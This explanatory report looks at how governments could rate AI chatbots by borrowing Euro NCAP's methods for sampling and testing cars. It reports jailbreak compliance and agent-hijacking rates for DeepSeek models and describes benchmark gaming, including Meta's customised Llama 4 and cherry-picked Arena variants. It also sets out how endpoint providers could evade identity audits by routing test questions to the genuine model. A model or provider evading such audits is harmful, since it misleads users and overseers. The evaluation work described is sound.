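Euro NCAP tests one variant of each car it chooses, based on the best seller in the countries that the scheme covers. Only safety equipment that is standard across the whole range counts, apart from a few exceptions in individual tests. If the best seller has optional safety equipment, Euro NCAP adjusts its choice to get a car without it. Equipment sold by subscription counts as standard only if the maker provides it free while the rating is valid and for at least six years.

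These rules stop a carmaker from earning stars with an emergency-braking system that few buyers pay for. For AI, they would limit the rating to safeguards that every user gets without paying extra or changing a setting. If a developer offered its best protection for teenagers only to subscribers, the basic rating would exclude it.

Euro NCAP allows a second rating for a car with an optional safety pack if the maker expects three or four stars without it. The maker pays for the extra work, must offer the pack on every variant and must commit to fitting it to at least half the cars it sells while the rating is valid. Advertisements can't show the higher rating alone, except in countries where the pack is standard. An AI developer could get a second rating for a product tier with stronger safeguards on similar terms.

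Under a best-seller rule, testers would usually test a chatbot's free app on its default settings, but they would still have other choices to make.

The free version of an AI product may run a smaller model or reason for less time than the paid version. Many readers want to know whether a subscription is worth the money, so a tester could rate the free and standard paid versions separately.

**App or endpoint.** A developer endpoint may lack the app's instructions and filters, so a score from the endpoint may not apply to the app. Testers will still be tempted to publish it under the app's name, because automated tests are easier to run through an endpoint. For its 2025 tests of DeepSeek, CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using the app or an endpoint, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. Its results are therefore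 most relevant to companies that host DeepSeek's models and less relevant to people who use DeepSeek's own app.

**Reasoning setting.** For the main comparison in its DeepSeek V4 Pro report, CAISI ran every model at a very high reasoning setting, labelled "xhigh" or "max". This suits a study of capability, but a consumer rating should use the default setting, because most people probably never change it and because longer reasoning costs more and takes longer. The labels also aren't standardized, so one developer's "max" may involve much more computation than another's.

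**Language and region.** Kimi K2 Thinking was much more censored in Chinese than in English, and hardly censored at all in Spanish and Arabic. If the Spanish government had tested it only in Spanish, it would have missed the censorship, though its results would still have been accurate for most of its residents. A tester should test in the languages that people in its country speak, report the results for each language separately, and use the version that the developer offers in that country.

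The best seller is not always the right version to test, because some users will look for the weakest one. Euro NCAP generally uses the same variant for all its tests, even when another might perform worst. It makes an exception for whiplash, where it may test a different front seat if it has reason to think that seat protects significantly less well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is stricter about headlights. According to its *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car can win an award only if its headlights are rated acceptable or good on every trim level. The 2027 Kia Telluride qualifies only if it was built after June 2026, because earlier ones had headlights rated marginal.

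The headlight rule suits AI safeguards well because someone who wants help with a crime can try the free app, the paid app and the API, then use whichever refuses least. A developer's safeguard rating should therefore be based on the public version with the weakest safeguards, while its usefulness rating can be based on its best-selling version.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants its ratings to cover 85% of the conversations that residents have with AI products. The shares below are invented.

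| Version | Share of conversations | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, free app | 34% | 34% |
| B, free app | 17% | 51% |
| A, paid app | 11% | 62% |
| Office assistant built on A's model | 9% | 71% |
| C, free app | 8% | 79% |
| B, built into a phone | 6% | 85% |
| B, paid app | 4% | 89% |
| A, paid app on its highest reasoning setting | 3% | 92% |
| Companion app for teenagers, built on an open-weight model | 2% | 94% |
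| Coding agent with access to the user's files | 2% | 96% |
| Open-weight model hosted without filters | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| About 40 others | 3.5% | 100% |

Six versions are enough, but they leave out the companion app, the coding agent and the unfiltered model, which would probably worry a safety official most. Adding these three brings the total to nine versions but raises coverage only to 89.5%. A tester that cared only about coverage would do better to add the two remaining versions of A and B instead, which would raise coverage to 92% with eight tests.

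A product with a small share of use can still cause a large share of the harm. Out of 100,000 conversations, 34,000 take place in A's free app and 2,000 in the companion app. If the free app gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the companion app in 30 of every 1,000, the free app produces 34 harmful answers and the companion app produces 60.

The coverage figure also depends on what the tester counts as one product. If it counts all of A's own versions as one product and all of B's as another, A has 48% of the market and B has 27%. With the office assistant and C included, four tests seem to cover 92% of the market, but the tester learns less than it would by testing six versions separately. The figure depends on how the tester measures use, too. A coding agent can process far more text in one session than a person exchanges with a chatbot in a day, so it would rank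 higher by amount of text than by number of conversations. A tester that publishes a coverage figure should state what it counted as one product and how it measured use.

### How the choice of models can change the result

In CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek, the choice of models mattered for some findings and hardly at all for others. DeepSeek was an obvious Chinese developer to test because downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software-engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. The security gap was wider, so the choice of models mattered less there. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely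 as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task.

On 29 September, DeepSeek (2025) released V3.2-Exp on its app, website and endpoint and cut its endpoint prices by more than half. CAISI published its results the next day. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested the new version, which might make some of the results moot.

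Omitting V3.2-Exp made little difference for capability. DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus, an intermediate version that CAISI had not tested either. V3.2-Exp scores 144 on Epoch AI's capability index, and DeepSeek's August model, V3.1, scores 141.

CAISI's cost finding may have been out of date on the day it appeared. CAISI found that an American model of similar ability cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, or 65 cents for every dollar spent on DeepSeek. The Decoder (2025) lists DeepSeek's price cuts as 50% to 75%, depending on the type of text. A job that had cost a dollar on DeepSeek would now cost between 25 and 50 cents, which is less than on the American model. This rough calculation assumes that CAISI used the old list prices and that the new version needs about as much text for each task.

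CAISI could hardly have tested a model released a day before publication. To avoid this problem, a scheme can set a cut-off date in advance and publish it next to the exact versions tested. Under Euro NCAP's rules, a maker whose car is about to be replaced can ask for the new version to be tested instead, but it must take over the cost if this would push publication into a later year. AI developers nearly always have another version coming, so a tester that agreed to every such request might never publish.

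The choice of comparison models also affects the ranking. In scores that CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 86.2% of the problems in one maths benchmark and 77.6% in another. GPT-5 solved 91.8% and 91.9%, while Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 82.2% and 66.7%. If Opus 4 had been the only American model in the comparison, DeepSeek would have led in maths. When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", he was generalising from three versions of its models to the whole company.

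### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers can also bias a ranking if they can choose which version of a model appears in it. The clearest case involves Chatbot Arena, a privately run website that, like France's compar:IA, scores models from contests judged by its visitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had tested many private variants of a model and published only the score of the one they released. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

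Even if all 27 variants are equally good, the best score will be too high. Each measured score is the variant's true score plus an error, because the site has only a limited number of votes. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two-thirds of scores fall within 15 points of the truth. The best of 27 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the middle. So the expected best score is

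true score + (2.0 × 15) = true score + 30 points.

The expected excess is about 8 points with two variants, 23 with ten and 34 with 50, so most of the gain comes from the first ten. On the scale that such rankings commonly use, a 30-point lead means voters are expected to prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

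Singh and colleagues checked this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce this 17-point gap. If those are ordinary 95% margins, the standard deviation was closer to 10 points than 15, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. Two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

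In practice variants differ, so a developer that picks the highest scorer will often pick a better model. Suppose the variants' true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 21 points, and the highest of 27 is about 42 points above the average. About half of that lead is real and the rest is luck.

In its reply, the site's operator, now called Arena, argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It denied that its policy was hidden, saying that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also objected that the paper's simulation of score gains used an arbitrary amount of variation. By Arena's own analysis, the benefit was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank towards zero as new votes came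 in.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the error than about the arithmetic. If a developer tests fifty equally good variants and their scores have an error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average, which matches Arena's figure. New votes reduce this excess, but only gradually if the site pools them with the old ones. If a developer chose a variant whose score was 30 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 unbiased votes would cut the excess to about 15. Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

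Arena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison was unconvinced, because developers still have an incentive to submit dozens of variants and choose the winner, and the public never sees how the others did. Singh and colleagues propose banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting private variants to, for example, three at a time.

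"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Most of the 205 were open-weight or open-source. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. A government scheme needs a published rule for dropping products as well as for adding them, or the makers of weak products may press to have theirs removed.

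A government avoids the best-of-many problem in its own tests if it picks the version itself before anyone has seen a score. If it lets developers try several versions first, it can retest the chosen version on new tasks and publish only the new score, so that a lucky first result doesn't inflate the published one.

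## Obtaining a genuine sample

A tester that has decided to rate the free version of a chatbot, for example, needs to get the same chatbot that other users get. A maker that knows which car or account the tester will use can improve that one and leave the rest alone. The main ways of getting a sample differ in how much chance they give the maker to do this.

| How the tester gets the sample | With cars | With AI | What the maker could still do |
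| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous purchase | Buy from dealers | Pay for an ordinary account | Almost nothing to a car, but a developer might recognise the test questions |
| Random choice from the maker's stock | Pick cars at the factory or from a list | No close equivalent for hosted models | Prepare every car on the list |
| Submission by the maker | Euro NCAP does not allow it | Use a special endpoint or a version the developer sends in | Hand over something the public can't get |
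| Downloaded weights | None | Run an open-weight model on the tester's own machines | Serve a different version on its own website |

### How Euro NCAP gets its cars

Euro NCAP needs up to four cars for each assessment. If the model is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys them anonymously from one or more dealers, according to its *The Car Selection Explained*. It gives the maker the vehicle identification numbers only once the cars are at the laboratory, and asks the maker to confirm their specification. If the maker has changed a part since building those cars, it can ask for the current part to be fitted, but Euro NCAP does not allow prototype parts.

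Carmakers often want a rating ready for the launch, before dealers have any cars to sell. Euro NCAP may then visit the factory and pick cars at random, or draw VINs at random from a list supplied by the maker. A list gives a weaker guarantee than a purchase because the maker could take special care over every car on it. If inspectors found suspicious parts, Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting (VSSTR) Protocol* (2019) rated the need for a repeat test as high when the cars came from a maker's list and low when Euro NCAP had bought them anonymously.

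Under the 2026 rules, Euro NCAP requires every test car to come from the normal production line and to be legal to sell without modification. The maker must supply a certificate of conformity for each car before testing starts. The car must also have the latest software for that model. The laboratory compares the version shown on the dashboard screen with the one the maker declared, and Euro NCAP publishes the version number on its website.

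Inspectors sometimes find a part labelled "sample" or "prototype". Even if the part has nothing to do with safety, the label casts doubt on where the whole car came from, so Euro NCAP repeats the test at the maker's expense and withholds the star rating until it has the new result. For its next two models, the maker also can't have the test cars selected from a VIN list. Euro NCAP must get those cars another way, such as from dealers' stock, and at least a month after the first customers receive theirs. If the maker refuses to pay for the repeat test, Euro NCAP can pay for it and will publish that it found prototype parts.

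Under the 2019 rules, the original result stood if every relevant score in the repeat test was at least 85% of the first one and the car's structure and safety equipment behaved the same way. A car that first scored 4 points for the chest, for example, needed at least 3.4 in the repeat. An AI tester that compares a submitted model with a purchased one will need a similar margin, because two runs of the same model also give slightly different scores.

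AI testers can borrow most of these rules, but they should identify the sample to the developer later. Euro NCAP can safely tell a carmaker which cars it has bought because the cars are already in the laboratory. A chatbot account stays connected to the developer's servers, so a developer that learned of it before the test could give it better treatment. It is safer to disclose the account, dates, settings and model version after the test but before publication, so that the developer can still point out mistakes.

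Staying anonymous is also harder than when buying a car from a dealer. A government payment card, a government network address, or a thousand exam questions sent in one night could reveal the tester. A tester could spread its questions over several accounts and mix them with ordinary requests. It could also ask a large group of volunteers to lend their existing accounts and choose some at random, which is probably the closest a hosted product can come to random selection at the factory.

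### Downloading the weights: GLM-5.2

An open-weight model avoids many of these problems. The tester can download it without asking for special access and run it where the developer cannot see the questions or change the model during the test. But the tester has to set the model up correctly, and the result may not match what the developer serves to its customers.

CAISI faced both issues when it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, on its own servers. It could use weights stored at 16 bits per number or a version compressed ("quantized") to 8 bits, which needs roughly half the memory but is less precise. CAISI chose the 8-bit version based on Z.ai's listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model endpoints, so the choice was an informed guess about what Z.ai's own users get.

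It ran the model with the settings that Z.ai recommends, including maximum reasoning. For the maths tests it also used Z.ai's instructions to the model on how to lay out its answer. Without them, scores were 5% to 10% lower. The five models in the main comparison were within four points of each other on each maths benchmark, so omitting these few lines of instructions could have changed their order.

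To rule out mistakes in its setup, CAISI then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one on graduate-level science and one on competition maths. It reproduced those scores, which would probably have been lower if the installation had been faulty or compression had damaged the model.

This check also made CAISI's less favorable findings more credible, because the copy it tested had matched Z.ai's own scores on other benchmarks, so a broken copy was an unlikely explanation for low scores. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software benchmark that CAISI had written and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker even than the older Opus 4.6.

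However, matching a model's scores in science and maths does little to show how it handles dangerous requests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, so its safeguard findings apply to self-hosted copies. It cautioned that they may not hold for Z.ai's own service. A consumer rating would need a second test through an ordinary Z.ai account.

Waiting for the weights also takes time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The two bodies ran only a selection of their tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate's margin of error was wider than for the other models. They could probably have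 run the full set if they had waited a few more days, but officials would have had the results later.

### Access with the filters off

CAISI queried the closed American models through hosted services, with the system-level safeguards switched off for the capability tests. If a filter blocks a hacking task, the tester records a failure even if the model could have done it. The models' refusal training stayed in place.

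A tester needs the developer's consent to test a model without its filters, because the filters run on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and an ordinary account can't turn them off. The developer has to set up an unfiltered endpoint and give the tester access. A tester can buy an ordinary account without the developer's help, and testing through it shows what a member of the public would get.

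CAISI used one hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, to test both capability and safeguards. In the capability test, with filters off, Opus 4.8 reached 38.1% of the possible milestones and GLM-5.2 reached 21.4%. For the safeguard test, CAISI gave the public versions of the models ten of the tasks and counted how many of a possible 300 messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. An attacker can therefore use GLM-5.2's full capability, though it is lower, while an attacker with an ordinary Opus account may get much less than 38.1% suggests. A table that gave only the capability scores would make Opus look like the bigger risk to the public, even though it may not be.

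A filters-off endpoint is also a sample submitted by the developer. The tester usually has to take the developer's word that the model behind it is the same one the public uses. The arrangement can also make the tester dependent on the companies it rates.

### The Llama 4 that the public did not get

When a developer supplies the sample, the model tested may differ from the one released. When Meta launched its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, but the version people could download was a different model. The score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

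Many users soon remarked that the model behaved very differently on the leaderboard than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended instructions, according to Interconnects' *Llama 4*. The site's operator released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review. In these, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). This chattier style may well have won visitors' votes without making the answers more accurate.

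In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. It promised to add the downloadable version and tighten its rules. According to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry experimental. But people can easily drop a label when they repeat a ranking, and most readers of "Llama 4 is second" would have assumed it meant the version they could get.

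A government scheme could have prevented this by downloading the released model itself. If it has to accept a submission because a product isn't out yet, it can mark the score as provisional and repeat part of the test on a purchased or downloaded copy after launch. If the two scores differ by more than the published margin, the new score should replace the provisional one. A version of Euro NCAP's penalty for prototype parts would also work well here, and a developer caught submitting a special version could lose the right to a launch-day rating for its next two models.

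### Checking which model an endpoint serves

Even a tester that buys an ordinary account can't see which model is answering. The company running an endpoint can save money by compressing the model or by sending some requests to a cheaper one. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could often name their family and developer but gave reliable details of their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make some of them claim to be Llama.

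Statistical tests work better because each model has its own habits of wording. A tester collects answers from the endpoint and from a copy known to be genuine, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a fairly simple version:

1. Choose 25 prompts. In the main test, each prompt was a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue.
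2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint, and as many from the published weights, with the same settings.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, position by position, and count how often the same character appears in the same place.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. One way is to shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time.

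The distance in step 4 is

average match within the genuine set + average match within the endpoint's set − 2 × average match between the sets.

As an invented example, suppose two genuine answers match in 12% of positions on average. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answers will match each other and the genuine answers at about the same rate, so the distance will be about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If its answers are more repetitive, they might match each other in 20% of positions and the genuine answers in only 11%, which gives a distance of 12 + 20 − 22 = 10 points. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance that large, the tester concludes that the endpoint is serving something different.

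Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1% or less, so chance would explain fewer than one of the 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were as far from the genuine model as an entirely different model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection.)

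A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. The company might have compressed the model, added a hidden watermark or made a mistake in its settings. The answers may also differ without being worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance separating the two sets of answers and a model's accuracy on programming problems.

Later researchers found weaknesses in this approach. When Cai and colleagues tried the same test on smaller models compressed to 8 bits, it caught them less than 20% of the time. They also described ways to cheat, such as sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, responded with a method that uses ordinary-looking queries. It ranks each answer from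 the endpoint among many answers from a genuine copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

Honest companies can fail such tests too, because they choose different settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these choices from a swapped model. Their software runs a genuine copy and measures how surprising each answer from the endpoint would be if that copy had written it:

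surprise score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

A legitimate change of settings shifts the scores of nearly all the answers together, so the software first finds the temperature that brings the average score back to about zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If one answer in ten comes from another model, some of those answers will still score that high. Mei and colleagues set the limit on high scores by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible settings and counting how many each produced. In one of their setups, an endpoint fails if more than five of its 200 answers score above 3.

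The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints treated as honest. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setup. Under the same allowance for honest settings, the methods of Gao and Zhu never caught it. But the new method caught the substitution at most 7% of the time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with long answers.

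A government should be careful about accusing a company on this evidence. If it tests 100 endpoints and five are dishonest, it would wrongly flag six or seven honest endpoints at a 6.9% false-alarm rate, and catch three or four dishonest ones at a 69% detection rate. Most of the honest endpoints had much lower false-alarm rates. Repeating the test with new questions would clear most of those flagged by chance, but not a company whose unusual settings cause the failure. One endpoint that openly added its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. So the tester needs to ask the company about its settings before publishing anything.

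All these methods require a genuine copy for comparison, so they work on closed models only if the tester uses the developer's official endpoint as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a test of this kind for resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's endpoint and about 37% through all three resellers. They stress that a failed identity check supports a suspicion but does not prove it or show intent. A government tester should avoid unofficial resellers, even though buying through one would help hide the tester's identity.

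Here too, a change of settings is hard to distinguish from a change of model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slight change of temperature only 8% of the time. But it flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the reasoning effort had changed.

In a rating scheme, these tests may be best used to compare two accounts with the same developer. The tester would send the same harmless questions through the developer's special endpoint and through an account bought anonymously. Filters should rarely interfere with such questions, so the answers should be similar if both accounts reach the same model. The tester would also compare two anonymous accounts with each other to learn how much ordinary customers' answers vary. If the special endpoint's answers differed by more than that, the developer would have to explain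 why. Comparing answers from two dates in the same way can help detect an update.

Stronger checks are possible if the company running the model cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) has the company and the tester use the same random seed, the starting number that determines the "random" word choices. A genuine copy of the model should then produce almost the same words, and the method detected heavy compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or word fragments. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can certify which model is running. Cryptographic proofs are another option. Gao and colleagues cited a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a tiny image model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers language models with up to 70 billion parameters by checking only a sample of the computation, so it can miss errors outside that sample. None of these checks can show that other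 customers' requests are treated the same way unless the company applies the checks to those requests too.

### The legal right to test

NHTSA can crash a car it has bought because it owns the car, but an AI account is a continuing contract that the developer can suspend. OpenAI's terms of use have prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures, which is what a safeguard test tries to do. A tester can ask ordinary questions through a purchased account with little legal risk, but before attacking the safeguards it should have written permission or the protection of a law. A developer could give permission without knowing which accounts the tester uses, by agreeing in advance to let a named agency run tests during a given year.

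Location can also be an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic bars sales in regions it does not support, and that OpenAI warns of suspension for using or reselling its service from unsupported countries. A government in one of those places can't simply buy an account, but it can still test open-weight models.

The American and British testing bodies have no legal power to demand more. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AI developers have no legal duty to listen to the US centre and that Britain's AISI has no direct regulatory powers. The US centre's access to OpenAI and Anthropic rests on relationships that began under the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

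Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate serious risks at EU level. It can demand access through an endpoint or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

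The Commission could probably use this power to demand a version with the filters off, though the Act does not mention filters. Using it for a regular public ranking would be much harder. The Act ties each evaluation to compliance or serious risk, so the Commission could not demand access just to rank chatbots, and it must protect any trade secrets it learns. A European rating scheme would therefore need a separate legal power, or would have to base its public table on purchased accounts and downloaded weights.

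## Designing the test and setting its conditions

Once a tester has a genuine copy of each product, it has to decide what tasks to set and under what conditions. Governments published a good deal of advice on this in 2026. In January, CAISI released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, in which software marks the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST followed it in February with AI 800-3, a report on the statistics. The same month, NAAIMES, the international network of government evaluators, listed its points of agreement. Its fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July and builds on the American draft.

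All this advice is voluntary, and most of it concerns AI testing in general. A public ranking needs stricter rules because a small difference in test conditions can change which product ranks first.

### Defining what the score means

Suppose a government wants to rate how well chatbots help tenants. It might define this as giving correct answers that tenants can act on to the kinds of questions they take to advice services in this country, since "good at tenancy law" is too vague to test. NAAIMES asks testers to write such a definition in advance, state what it leaves out and measure distinct skills separately. For example, one chatbot may misread a photographed lease, while another reads it correctly but gets the law wrong. Testers can distinguish these faults by giving every chatbot some questions with a photographed lease and others with a typed one.

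AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight practices that the network's members agree on. The first is setting clear objectives. Others include making tests repeatable, estimating uncertainty and writing headline findings that non-specialists can understand. The members did not settle whether a test should rest on a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the quality being measured could lead to real harm. A usefulness rating does not need a risk model, but without one, a tester would struggle to explain why a higher safety score means a lower risk of harm.

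They also agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but they did not agree on how. The lack of an agreed method complicates a consumer rating, since consumers use systems. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's AI Safety Institute has since proposed an approach. Evaluators would build a realistic test environment and use a mix of fixed rules, AI judges and people to assess both the outcome and how the system reached it.

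### Choosing the tasks

The tasks have to represent whatever the definition covers. For the tenancy test, the tester could take a year of questions from advice services, remove personal details and draw a random sample within each topic, so that deposits and evictions come up about as often as tenants ask about them. Existing public benchmarks are cheaper to use, and NAAIMES suggests looking at them first. It also recommends reading individual tasks where possible, because a benchmark may not measure what its makers claim.

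NAAIMES warns that marking answers automatically pushes testers towards tasks that a machine can easily score. For example, software can mark a multiple-choice quiz on housing law in seconds, but the quiz doesn't resemble the questions tenants ask.

The tasks must also be hard enough to separate the products. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber test sets, so AISI could not tell how much further their abilities went. A set that is too hard also fails to separate the products, because they all score close to zero.

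Test writers are not very good at predicting which tasks will be hard for a model. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), NIST analysed the answers of 22 models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and found that the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A trial run on a few older models would probably predict difficulty better.

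### Secret tasks or public ones

If the tester publishes its tasks, anyone can look for mistakes in the answer key, and a developer that disputes its score can repeat the test. But developers can also train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. Keeping the tasks secret makes that harder, but then readers have to trust the tester's answer key. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes marking errors in a public customer-service benchmark. AI agents lost marks for correct work, which made them look overconfident. If the tasks had been secret, nobody outside the testing body could have found those errors.

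Secret tasks also become less secure with use, because every question put to a hosted model goes to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, where someone could store it. A tester that reuses the same tasks for years can't be sure they are still secret.

NIST is now trying secret test data in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), volunteer data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can get, and in return learn how leading models perform on it. Volunteer model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data, which the model providers never see. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its score with a measure of uncertainty.

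The first three tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*, require a model to interpret images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variations in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. NIST started with results from a single example model and scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August. It plans to expand in four phases with no fixed dates, from a handful of extra tests and models to hundreds of tasks.

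AITE's named results, common scoring and unseen data are useful parts of a comparative rating scheme. But developers decide whether to take part and which model to submit, so weak products may never appear. The current tasks would also give a household very little help in choosing a chatbot. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new tasks. A rating scheme that accepted tasks from outsiders would need a rule to stop developers, and firms close to them, from supplying any.

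A tester can compromise between keeping tasks secret and making them public. It can publish a representative sample of tasks, with the products' full answers, and hold back the rest. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends something similar for records of agent tests. A tester can also retire tasks and publish them after use. With a pool of 900 tasks, for example, it could release 300 after each annual round and write 300 new ones. Outsiders could then check old scores in detail, and the 600 remaining tasks would link one year's results to the next. The drawback is the cost of writing 300 good tasks every year.

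Some tasks, such as a working exercise in attacking a hospital network, should stay secret even after the tester stops using them. AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold sensitive material of this kind. The tester could let a few outside specialists inspect such tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

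### Identical conditions or the best for each product

In a frontal crash test, every car hits the same barrier at the same speed, but each uses its own airbags. An AI tester similarly has to separate the conditions it imposes from the features that are part of the product. This is harder than with cars, because several settings could count as either.

NAAIMES calls for identical marking in every case, since otherwise the tester may be comparing markers rather than products. It says that how far to standardise the conditions under which a product answers depends on the purpose of the test.

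Testing every product under identical conditions lets readers attribute differences in scores to the products and gives the tester few opportunities to favour one. But a fixed set-up can suit one model better than another. For example, instructions that the tester developed using an OpenAI model may confuse a Mistral model, which would then score badly on tasks it can do.

The alternative is to search for the settings that get the best performance from each model, which testers call elicitation. This suits a security agency, because capable attackers will do the same. However, the score then depends partly on the tester's skill. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and found that methods often transfer poorly from one model to another. If a team spends two weeks tuning the set-up for one model and two days on the next, some of the gap between their scores will come from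 the difference in effort.

The choice of settings matters because it can change scores by more than the gap between rival products. Scaffolds are one example, as AISI's results on software problems showed. A token budget, which limits how much text a model can process during a task, matters most on long tasks. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, and no model did so with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, in AISI's research, about 8% of cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million.

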